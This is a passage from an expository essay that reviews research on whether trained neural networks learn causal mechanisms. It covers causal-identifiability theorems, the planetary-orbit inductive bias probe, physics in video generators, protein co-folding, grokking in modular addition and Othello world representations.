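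Richens and Everitt also note that an incentive to learn causes does not guarantee that a system will learn them. If the training data do not determine the causal model, no system can learn it from them, so none can be relied on to adapt to changed conditions. Their example is a system that predicts a label from features which the label causes. The system can learn how often each combination of label and features occurs, but it cannot in general infer the direction of causation from those frequencies. Unlabelled features from the changed conditions may supply the missing information.

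The theorem does not involve description length either. It shows that someone could reconstruct a causal model from the system's decisions, but the system might store that information in a long and unreadable form. The result therefore supports a causal reading of robust systems, but not the claim that they represent causal information concisely.

A sequel by the same group is about goals instead of changed conditions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can reach sequences of up to n sub-goals in an environment it observes fully. The agent's success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible one. From its choices they can recover the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

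√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The error is at most 0.05 when P = 0.5, n is 201 and the agent performs as well as possible. An agent with a high failure rate must still have an accurate model if n is large enough. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though their agent failed completely at some goals.

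The result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues construct one that acts optimally whatever the probabilities are, so its choices carry no information about them. They also show that an agent needs less causal knowledge to achieve long-term goals than to act well under changed conditions. If X and Y change in the same time step, an agent can reach its goals by knowing how each action affects the pair, without knowing whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

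The sequel adds little to the case for passive predictors. A network trained to predict the next state from the current state and an action already has the kind of model that Richens and colleagues recover. It remains open whether the network has learned the causal relations within a state. The 2024 theorem comes closer to premise 3, but the designers of a Scientist AI would have to test whether the theorem's condition holds, by checking predictions under interventions absent from the training data.

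### Acting and reading about actions

These results suggest a serious objection to the Scientist AI proposal. If observation does not determine causes, it may seem that a system has to act on the world to understand it, and that one that only reads is in the same position as the diary keeper who never touches the hose. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I* uses the limits of observation to reject the idea that a good enough representation of observed data could answer questions about interventions.

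The reply is that interventions matter, but the learner need not carry them out itself. A laboratory notebook entry such as "we set Y to 1 in 100 trials, and X was 1 in 51 of them" is evidence against the reverse model for anyone who reads it. Bengio and colleagues expect the training data to include observations from medical studies and replicated experimental measurements.

Useful interventions also occur without an experimenter. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) gives the example of the draft lottery that Angrist used in 1990 to estimate the effects of military service. People who volunteer may differ from those who do not in background and in many other ways. A lottery separates service from these usual causes, so it works much like an intervention.

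Records of actions can show what the actions cause only under certain conditions. In Murphy's account, the choice of action may depend only on recorded information and on randomness unrelated to the outcome, and the actions must cover enough of the possibilities. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked weak, and nobody wrote down how they looked, the drug could appear harmful when it was not, and collecting more records of the same kind would not correct the error.

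Bengio and colleagues explicitly require that, as the dataset grows, it come to contain as much information about the causal model as all the observable variables together could provide. They do not show that existing records meet this requirement. They also suggest training the system on statements about interventions, generated from its own candidate causal models, so that it learns to predict the effects of publishing its answers. The system can learn from these statements what an intervention is, but not which candidate is correct, because each statement follows from a candidate it already has.

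A system that acts has the further advantage of choosing its experiments. Murphy's system keeps a set of weighted models and looks for the experiment whose outcome would best distinguish them. It starts with two or three experiments and then chooses 22 more for chemistry, 4 for glucose and 8 for nerve cells. *The Causal Description Gap* gives a lower limit on the number required. If N models fit the passive data but each predicts different effects, and every experiment has at most R possible results, then a method that always identifies the right model needs t experiments in the worst case, where

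R^t ≥ N.

With a million candidates and two possible results per experiment, t is at least 20, even if the results contain no noise. The same limit applies to experiments that other people have run and recorded. A passive system could learn from 20 such records, but only if people happened to run the right 20 experiments. It could also identify a missing experiment for a person to run.

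## Tests on physical systems

Physics offers the clearest test of whether a trained network has found a simple causal law, because researchers can generate the data from a law they already know. A network may predict badly even on new data of the kind it trained on (a failure of prediction), predict well there but badly outside the range of its training data (a failure of extrapolation), or predict accurately using something other than the law (a failure of mechanism). A failure of mechanism may show only when researchers ask a new kind of question or change one of the causes.

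### Ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran such a test on planetary orbits. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and one to ten planets. They chose the masses, distances and orbital shapes at random from ranges typical of known planetary systems. The planets followed Newton's laws, but the simulation left out their pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's.

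The researchers recorded the positions in each solar system every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate, which ran from −50 to 50 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, into 7,000 intervals and gave every interval its own symbol, or token. Each solar system then became a sequence of tokens, like a text. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens to predict the next token.

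The network's predictions of orbits in new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that leaves each planet where it was. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

### The inductive bias probe

To find out whether Newtonian mechanics lay behind these predictions, Vafa and colleagues started from the no-free-lunch theorem. Any learner that does well from a few examples must favour some functions over others. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should favour functions of the quantities that matter in it, which are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Together, these make up the state of the system. The test, which they call an inductive bias probe, has five steps:

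1. Make 100 small datasets. In each one, take 100 points from the orbits and attach to each a number computed from the state by a rule specific to that dataset.
2. Train a separate copy of the network on each dataset to predict that number. This further training is called fine-tuning.
3. Give all the copies the same new inputs and record their predictions.
4. Check which inputs the copies treat alike. If they rely on the state, they should give similar predictions for similar states and different predictions for different ones.
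5. Compare the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

The probe does not ask whether each prediction is correct, because many functions fit 100 examples.

A simpler version works for systems with a limited number of states. In one example, someone walks along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers label each position 0 or 1 at random and fine-tune the network on some labelled sequences. If the network keeps track of position, it should then give the same label to every sequence that ends at position 2. One score measures how often it treats sequences with the same end position alike, and another measures how well it tells different positions apart. Both are needed, since a network that always outputs 1 would get a perfect first score without distinguishing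 any positions.

On the orbits, the network did badly. It often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

### Forces and the formulas fitted to them

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network could predict the gravitational force on a planet. They fine-tuned it on the true forces at 1% of the points on the planets' orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly.

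Next, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems. They took five samples of 1,000 predictions each and called these samples galaxies. For each sample, they used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fitted the predictions. In the formulas, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

| Source of the formula | Force is proportional to |
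|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these formulas resembles Newton's law. Those for samples 2, 3 and 5 omit the distance, and their values can only vary between 0.54 and 1. Under Newton's law, the force on a planet at the inner edge of the simulated range would be 19,600 times as strong as the force on a planet of the same mass at the outer edge.

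The oracle for this test had no built-in physics either. It predicted the force from the two most similar states in its training data. Its predictions were good, and symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from them for all five samples. This shows that symbolic regression can find the law from accurate predictions. However, the oracle received the masses and distances directly, while the network had to infer them from positions.

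Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on "piecemeal heuristics", rules of thumb tied to particular tasks, and extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. The formulas are weaker evidence for this than the poor predictions. According to the paper's appendix, all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network. Symbolic regression returns the best formula it can find, even if no short formula fits well. Five different formulas therefore suggest that the network's predictions follow no simple rule, not that it contains five rules.

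In one test, three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the positions of a planet at 450 times, with a number attached to ten of them. The models were not told that these numbers were forces. Most of their predictions of the numbers at the other times were poor. Newton's law of gravitation appears many times in such models' training data, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

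### Walks on a line and games of Othello

Outside physics, Vafa and colleagues applied the simpler version of the probe to walks on a line and to the board game Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on a board of 64 squares, and the networks received only the list of squares played. After training, every network's top prediction was a legal move 100% of the time for the walks and more than 99% for Othello. The table gives the probe's scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the predictions carry no information about the state.

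| Network | Line: same position treated alike | Line: different positions told apart | Othello: same board treated alike | Othello: different boards told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without training on moves | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

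The networks did better on lines with fewer positions. Training the Othello transformer on 20 million games made it no better at treating identical boards alike, and worse at telling different boards apart.

Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason. The networks were more likely to confuse two different boards when both allowed exactly the same next moves. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. A network fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often got some tiles wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

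This fits the training objective, which rewards predicting the next move, but not a general preference for short programs. The rules of Othello are short, and a program that applies them has to track the whole board, because the legal moves at one turn do not determine those at the next.

The networks had still learned something useful about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to decide which colour had more tiles, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% without the earlier training on games. Networks with better probe scores also tended to do better on such tasks.

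### Data, design and probe

One rival explanation is that the data were not varied enough to require forces. The simulated planets did not affect one another, so Kepler's ellipses were enough to predict every orbit. A planet's mass also has almost no influence on its path around a much heavier star, so a network cannot infer that mass from the positions. Without the mass, it cannot work out the strength of the force.

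The researchers' tests partly allow for this. In the test on our own solar system, they rescaled the forces for each planet so that its mass made no difference. In the larger test, fine-tuning included two force values from each test orbit. They trained another network on 10 million pairs of bodies with similar masses, which makes both masses matter. It still did badly on the probe, and symbolic regression gave a force proportional to m₁/e^r. But two isolated bodies also move on ellipses, and none of these datasets contained three bodies that noticeably pull on one another. In such systems, Kepler's laws would fail and learning forces would help a network more.

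In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the design of the network and the form of its data. Turning positions into tokens hides which positions are close together, so the network has to learn this from examples. They examined the network published by Vafa and colleagues using a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers fitted to recover some quantity. The coordinates recovered from the token representations had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. The network therefore lacked the accurate distances it would need to compute gravity accurately.

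In smaller experiments on sine waves, Liu and colleagues measured how this map of positions depends on the number of intervals V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of intervals therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

They then trained transformers on coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that the networks learned to cope with their own small errors. These networks predicted orbits better than those trained on tokens, but what they learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). The pattern reversed when the networks could use only the last two positions, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

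The reason is clear from the equation of motion. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) × (Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network with only two positions has to compute something like a. A network with 100 can fit an ellipse and continue it, which also gave more accurate predictions far ahead because noise in any single position mattered less.

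This result is the best available evidence on why the original network failed, and it counts against the claim that ordinary training finds causes by itself. The network with 100 positions had all the information that the network with two positions had, but it learned Kepler's description, which is short but does not include the cause of the motion. The restriction to two positions resembles the preference for few direct causes that the Scientist AI's prior is supposed to have, so the result is compatible with the argument for such a system.

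The experiments were simpler than the original, with one time step and the same star mass throughout. Liu and colleagues only speculate that a Newtonian network would perform better in unfamiliar situations.

The inductive bias probe may also miss knowledge that a network holds in some other form. The published network predicted positions far more precisely than its token representations suggest, so it must have held the finer detail somewhere. Vafa and colleagues reply that many quantities may be readable from inside a network, but that the way it learns new tasks shows which ones it uses. For Othello, the length of fine-tuning made little difference to the transformer's scores. The probe therefore measures something practical, but a low score does not prove that the network lacks the information.

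Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, call the orbit study the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. They conclude that training must encourage a network to organise its knowledge into mechanisms, because researchers cannot later extract mechanisms that the network never learned. The experiments with different numbers of past positions support this view. On all these interpretations, the network in the original study did not learn the mechanism, since it predicted new orbits accurately but failed when the researchers tested it on forces.

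### Video generators

In the orbit study, the new solar systems came from the same ranges as the training data. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested models outside their training ranges. They trained video generators from scratch on simulated two-dimensional scenes. In the simplest scene, a ball moves at a constant speed. The network receives three frames, enough to determine the speed, and has to produce the rest of the video.

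For speeds and sizes within the training range, a network with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, had an average error in speed of 0.012. The measurement method alone accounts for 0.010 of this. Outside the range, the error was 0.427. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. For a network with 90 million parameters, it was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

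In further experiments, the networks instead imitated the most similar training example, which Kang and colleagues call "case-based" behaviour. A network trained only on slow and fast balls tended to make a medium-speed ball slower or faster, like those it had seen. When the researchers narrowed the gap in the training speeds, it handled most of the missing speeds correctly. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a network sometimes made a slow ball turn round. A network that had seen red balls and blue squares turned a red square into a ball, and a blue ball into a square, in all 1,400 tests.

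This failure to extrapolate is also evidence about the mechanism the model learned. "The speed stays the same" is about as short as a physical law can be, and it fits all the training videos. A learner with a strong preference for short descriptions should have chosen it and applied it at every speed.

Variety in the data made more difference than quantity. In another test, each scene combined four of eight kinds of object, giving 70 possible combinations. People judged 67% of the videos of new combinations physically abnormal when training had covered 6 combinations, 18% when it had covered 30 and 10% when it had covered 60. The number of videos also rose from 0.6 million to 6 million, but in the experiments with speed, a hundredfold increase had not reliably helped. This supports premise 3's condition that the data be varied, though combining familiar events in new ways is easier than extending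 a law to new speeds.

Commercial and openly available video generators have since been trained on far more material. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them, including Google's Veo 3, by giving them a picture of a ball above the ground and having them generate its fall. The effective gravity is 2h/t², where h is the height of the fall and t is the time it takes. It ranged from 0.38 to 2.27 m/s², compared with 9.81 on Earth. At 1.81 m/s², the average for one of the smaller models, a fall of one metre takes 1.05 seconds instead of 0.45.

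A generated video has no fixed scale or clock, so slow motion alone need not be a mistake about physics. Thozhiyoor and colleagues therefore also dropped two balls from different heights in the same scene. The times have to satisfy

t₁² / t₂² = h₁ / h₂,

whatever the scale, the clock or the strength of gravity. A ball dropped from four metres must take exactly twice as long as one dropped from one metre. Most of the generators violated this rule, and larger versions did no better than smaller ones.

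Balls falling a few metres are ordinary events, so this looks like a failure of prediction and not only of extrapolation. The cause may not be a lack of information. Thozhiyoor and colleagues trained a small add-on for one generator with 100 clips of single falling balls, which raised the generator's effective gravity from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s². The add-on also improved drops of two balls and motion on slopes, neither of which was in the clips. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) reports that rewarding a generator for obeying Newton's laws in simulated videos improved its results on 361 real videos of falling objects.

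Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, looked for physical quantities inside three openly available generators. They fed the networks noisy versions of simulated, physically correct videos and fitted linear probes to the networks' activations. The probes recovered speed, direction, momentum and gravity accurately in most cases. For gravity and the angle at which an object was thrown, R² was 0.40 to 0.69 higher than for probes fitted directly to the input, even when the input was nearly free of noise. The networks had therefore computed something that was hard to read from the input. This information was mostly at the moving object, in 1–2% of the positions in the video.

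Some of the knowledge that seems to be missing in tests of generated videos may therefore be present in another form. But the videos in this study already followed the laws of physics, and recognising gravity in a correct video is different from using it to generate one. Kneifl and colleagues could reverse the direction of a rolling ball by changing the internal numbers that their probe had identified, which shows that the network used those numbers. They do not report such a result for gravity.

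Researchers also disagree about how much the design of video generators contributes to their violations of physics. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) traces the violations to flaws in the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions. *World Models* (2026), a survey, leaves open whether training on videos can ever be enough, or whether a system also needs interventions or built-in physics.

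### Proteins with altered binding sites

Many drugs work by attaching to a pocket in a protein. AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2, predicts the shape of a protein together with the position of a small molecule bound to it. Researchers call this co-folding. On a standard benchmark, it placed the molecule within 2 ångströms (0.2 millionths of a millimetre) of its true position in about 81% of cases, compared with 38% for the best earlier method of the same kind.

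In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) checked whether predictions of how a molecule binds to a protein respond to the forces that hold the molecule in place. They tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems on a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. They made three versions of the protein, each with different replacements for all 11 amino acids in contact with the ATP, and used physical simulations to estimate whether ATP would still bind.

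| Change to the binding site | Probability that ATP is bound, from simulation | Predictions of the four systems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | All place ATP correctly |
| Remove the side chains that hold ATP | 0.42 | All keep ATP in much the same position |
| Fill the site with bulky side chains | 0.00 | Some adapt slightly, and two keep ATP entirely inside |
| Replace each amino acid with a dissimilar one | 0.00 | ATP stays in the original site |

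Removing the side chains is the least informative of these tests, because ATP still has a fair chance of binding in the simulation. The other two changes leave no room for ATP. Some predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

This protein was in the systems' training data, but memorisation cannot fully explain the result, because three of the systems also kept the molecule in nearly the same position after every change to a second protein that was not in those data. Masters and colleagues then altered the binding sites of 285 proteins and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Where its confidence had been high, it placed the molecule correctly in 78% of cases before the changes and still placed it there in 42–52% afterwards.

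In another test, they changed the bound molecule instead of the protein. ATP carries a negative charge, which attracts it to the positively charged site. When they replaced its negatively charged part with a positively charged one, the simulations showed no binding, but two systems hardly moved the molecule. AlphaFold 3 and another system, Boltz-1, moved it partly out of the site only when the positive charge was highest, so they showed some response to electrical repulsion.

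Masters and colleagues think the systems' inputs explain much of this. Most co-folding systems search databases for related proteins and use them to predict the structure. After 11 changes to a long protein, the search will probably return the same relatives, so much of the input stays the same. The training data may also contribute, since they are largely structures with a bound molecule and include few examples of a molecule failing to bind to a pocket.

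Each change to the binding site is an intervention, and the systems often failed to predict its effect. Part of the difficulty is extrapolation, because proteins altered this drastically are unlike natural ones. But the main failure is that the systems do not capture the mechanism of binding. They predict natural structures accurately, yet their predictions often stay the same after researchers remove the physical reasons for binding. In these cases, they seem to rely on a shortcut, the resemblance to known proteins that bind similar molecules in the same place.

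## What inspection of trained networks finds

The tests on physical systems judged networks mostly by their predictions. Researchers can also read every parameter and intermediate number in a network, change any of them and run the network again. The field that tries to reconstruct a network's computation this way is called mechanistic interpretability, and a set of parts that together perform one task is called a circuit. The most complete reconstructions are of small networks trained on tasks with a short, known rule.

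### Addition around a circle

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock. With 113 numbers instead of 12, 55 + 71 is 126, or one full turn plus 13, so the answer is 13. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 56 comes after 55. The training data contained 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions.

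The trained network uses trigonometry. Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. To add a and b, the network goes through four steps:

1. It turns a into the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), which is a point on a circle, and does the same with b.
2. It combines the two points into one whose angle is the sum of their angles, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
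3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which has its highest value, 1, when c is the correct answer.
4. It repeats this for several frequencies, adds up the results for each c, and gives the answer with the highest total.

With a single frequency, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than some wrong ones. For k = 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we give them equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores 1.4.

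Nanda and colleagues found this method by applying a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves, to the network's parameters. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six had noticeable weight in the table that converts numbers into points, and the later layers used five of these. Of the 512 neurons in the main layer, 433 closely followed a single frequency. The formula in step 3, summed over the five frequencies, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's final scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%.

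To add two numbers modulo 113, a person would add them and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more. That rule is shorter in English, but rotations are convenient for a transformer, which works by multiplying and adding continuous quantities. The network learned a compact mechanism that predicts perfectly, though not the one a person would write first.

### The late jump in test accuracy

The network soon answered all the training questions correctly, but it did badly on new ones until about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Its accuracy on them then rose quickly to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

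Once they had identified the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could check how much earlier versions of the network relied on them. They measured the loss with only these frequencies left in the output, and again, on the training questions, with only these frequencies removed. Removing five frequencies should do little harm to a network that has memorised its answers, because memorised answers are spread over all the frequencies. The measurements divide training into three phases:

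- **Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400.** The network fits the training questions without using the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** The network relies more and more on the five frequencies, even for questions it has memorised, while its accuracy on new questions hardly changes.
- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** The memorised answers disappear from the parameters, and accuracy on new questions jumps.

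So the mechanism formed gradually, and most of it was in place before the jump. A test of predictions at epoch 9,000 would have suggested that the network had only memorised its training data. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as a move from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". The more useful question for the claim about simple mechanisms is why training replaced a solution that already fitted all the training data.

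### Efficient circuits and weight decay

The training procedure included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. In the notation of Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, the network minimises

log loss + (α/2) × (sum of the squared parameters),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term rewards confident correct answers, which usually require large parameters, and the second makes large parameters costly. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers with small parameters.

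Suppose a circuit that memorises answers has squared parameters summing to 1,600, while a general circuit reaches the same confidence with a sum of 400. Both fit the training data, but the penalty is 800α for the memorising circuit and 200α for the general one. Training can therefore reduce the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one. If the general circuit also takes longer to learn, the network memorises first and generalises later.

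A network that memorises must store another answer for each new training example, while a general circuit already gives the right answer. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that memorising would become less efficient as the dataset grew, while the general circuit's efficiency stayed the same. They confirmed this by comparing networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, with networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric circuit. Below some critical amount of data, memorising should be more efficient.

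This led to the surprising prediction that a network should lose the general method it has learned if training continues on too small a part of the data. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the questions until they answered perfectly, and then on small subsets. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining questions fell almost to zero, an effect the researchers call "ungrokking". As they had also predicted, this threshold hardly depended on the strength of the weight decay. In another 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training questions, at least six networks ended up with middling accuracy, as one would expect if the two circuits were about equally efficient.

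Description length gives a similar trade-off, like the one between the table of planetary positions and Kepler's laws. Listing the answers to 30% of the questions takes about 26,000 bits, at 6.8 bits per answer. Weight decay only partly resembles a preference for short descriptions. It acts like a bell-shaped prior around zero on each parameter, so it favours small parameters rather than short programs. In modular addition, both preferences favour the general rule once there are enough data.

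Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent has a similar implicit bias of its own. But Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) likewise concludes that the network memorises first and that weight decay then prunes what remains to a few frequencies.

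### Clocks and pizzas

Networks with different designs can learn different methods from the same data. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. They called the method found by Nanda and colleagues the "Clock". When they fixed attention to give every position equal weight, the network seemed to use another method, which they called the "Pizza".

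The Pizza method takes the point halfway between a and b instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies on the line from the centre to 2. So does the midpoint of 12 and 4, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies on the same line extended beyond the centre. All three pairs sum to 4 once we subtract 12 where necessary, so a network can find the sum by checking which line the midpoint is on. The method fails for numbers opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line.

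The score for a possible answer c in the Pizza method is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is absent from the Clock method and becomes small when a and b are nearly opposite. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. Accuracy rose from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. As the researchers gradually restored the attention mechanism, networks switched from the Pizza method to the Clock method. Wider networks switched only at higher levels of attention.

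A later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), disputes that there are two methods. The researchers compared whole groups of neurons with the same frequency in hundreds of networks. The supposed Clock networks had almost the same internal geometry as the Pizza networks, which was a disc produced by adding the two points. A design that kept the two inputs separate produced the surface of a ring, which becomes the disc when flattened. The researchers conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

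McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe one general method that covers all these networks. They compare it with the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and together they leave only one. The number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n, while a full table of answers has n² entries. In their experiments, the number of frequencies in trained networks grew logarithmically for both prime and composite moduli.

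Researchers agree that these networks use a few waves, but disagree on how the networks combine them. The agreement is encouraging for premise 3, because the short description held across different network designs. It is less encouraging for premise 4, because researchers who could inspect every parameter still needed years to settle on a description of a network that adds two numbers.

### The board in Othello models

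Legal moves in Othello, unlike sums in modular addition, depend on earlier moves, which determine a board position that is not in the network's input. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random games. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, they trained another network after removing every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on new games was still only 0.02%.

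Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the board from the network's internal numbers. The best linear probe got about 20% of the squares wrong, hardly better than on an untrained network. A small neural network used as a probe got 1.7% wrong, or about one square per board, compared with at least 25% on an untrained network. When the researchers changed the internal numbers so that the probe's output was a different board, they could also change the moves the network predicted.

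*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. Li and colleagues had tried to classify each square as black, white or empty, but the network records whether the square belongs to the player about to move, belongs to the opponent or is empty. With these categories, a linear probe works, and adding to the network's internal numbers can change the board they represent. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) finds that a linear probe works even on a network with one layer.

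Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and repeated the test. They report that they matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples, and that the features were similar between models.

These results are hard to reconcile with the low scores of Othello networks on the inductive bias probe, where the networks often treated different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a network that first updates its representation of the board and then works out the legal moves from it. The board is a compact latent variable, but the second step could consist of many separate rules for particular patterns of tiles, which may partly explain the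 low scores. *Emergent Linear Representations* also found hints that several circuits predict legal moves towards the end of the game. There is therefore much better evidence that the network represents the board compactly than that it represents the rules compactly.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

In a hidden Markov process, an unseen state changes at random and produces one visible symbol at each step. An ideal observer assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

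Suppose a machine starts in one of three equally probable settings, A, B and C. It prints "a" with a probability of 0.8 in setting A and 0.1 in each of the others. After each letter, it keeps its setting with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise moves to one of the other two at random. Once an observer has seen one "a", the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The possible change of setting makes them 0.73, 0.135 and 0.135, and a second "a" raises the probability of A to about 0.96. However long the sequence, the observer needs only the current values of these three probabilities to predict the rest of it.

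Since the numbers add up to 1, we can draw each set as a point in a triangle. For a process called Mess3, which also has three states, the points an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports training a transformer to predict the next symbol of this process, then looking for the fractal in its internal numbers. A linear projection of those numbers onto a plane closely resembled the fractal. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), the same kind of geometry appears in recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs.

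This is the closest match so far to what the Scientist AI argument requires, because the network tracks the probabilities of a latent variable that is absent from its data. But any ideal predictor of such a process must carry this information in some form, so log loss may explain the result without any preference for simplicity. The researchers also chose a process with only three hidden states and calculated the figure before looking for it.

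### Many partial rules

Other studies find mechanisms that are not compact. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of a general method. One neuron it examines promotes the answers "5", "05" and "005", and the paper classifies this neuron partly as a rule for results between 4 and 6.

An invented example shows how such rules could give an exact answer. For 47 + 38, one neuron might make answers from 80 to 89 more likely because of the numbers' size, and another might make answers ending in 5 more likely because the numbers end in 7 and 8. Only 85 satisfies both. With enough such neurons, a model could answer most questions correctly without a procedure for carrying digits, but it might fail on numbers that its rules cover poorly.

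The trigonometric method also combines partial evidence, since each frequency only narrows down the answer. But its parts can be described more briefly than a collection of unrelated rules, each of which needs its own description. All the waves follow one formula, so given the formula, specifying five frequencies out of 56 takes only about 22 bits.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that such disorder is typical of networks trained by gradient descent. It hypothesises that their representations tend to be "fractured", with redundant functions where one would do, and "entangled", so that behaviours that should be independent influence one another. A network's method of addition would be fractured, for instance, if it used one set of neurons for sums below 50 and an unconnected set for larger sums. The network could still add correctly, so its predictions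 would not reveal the problem.

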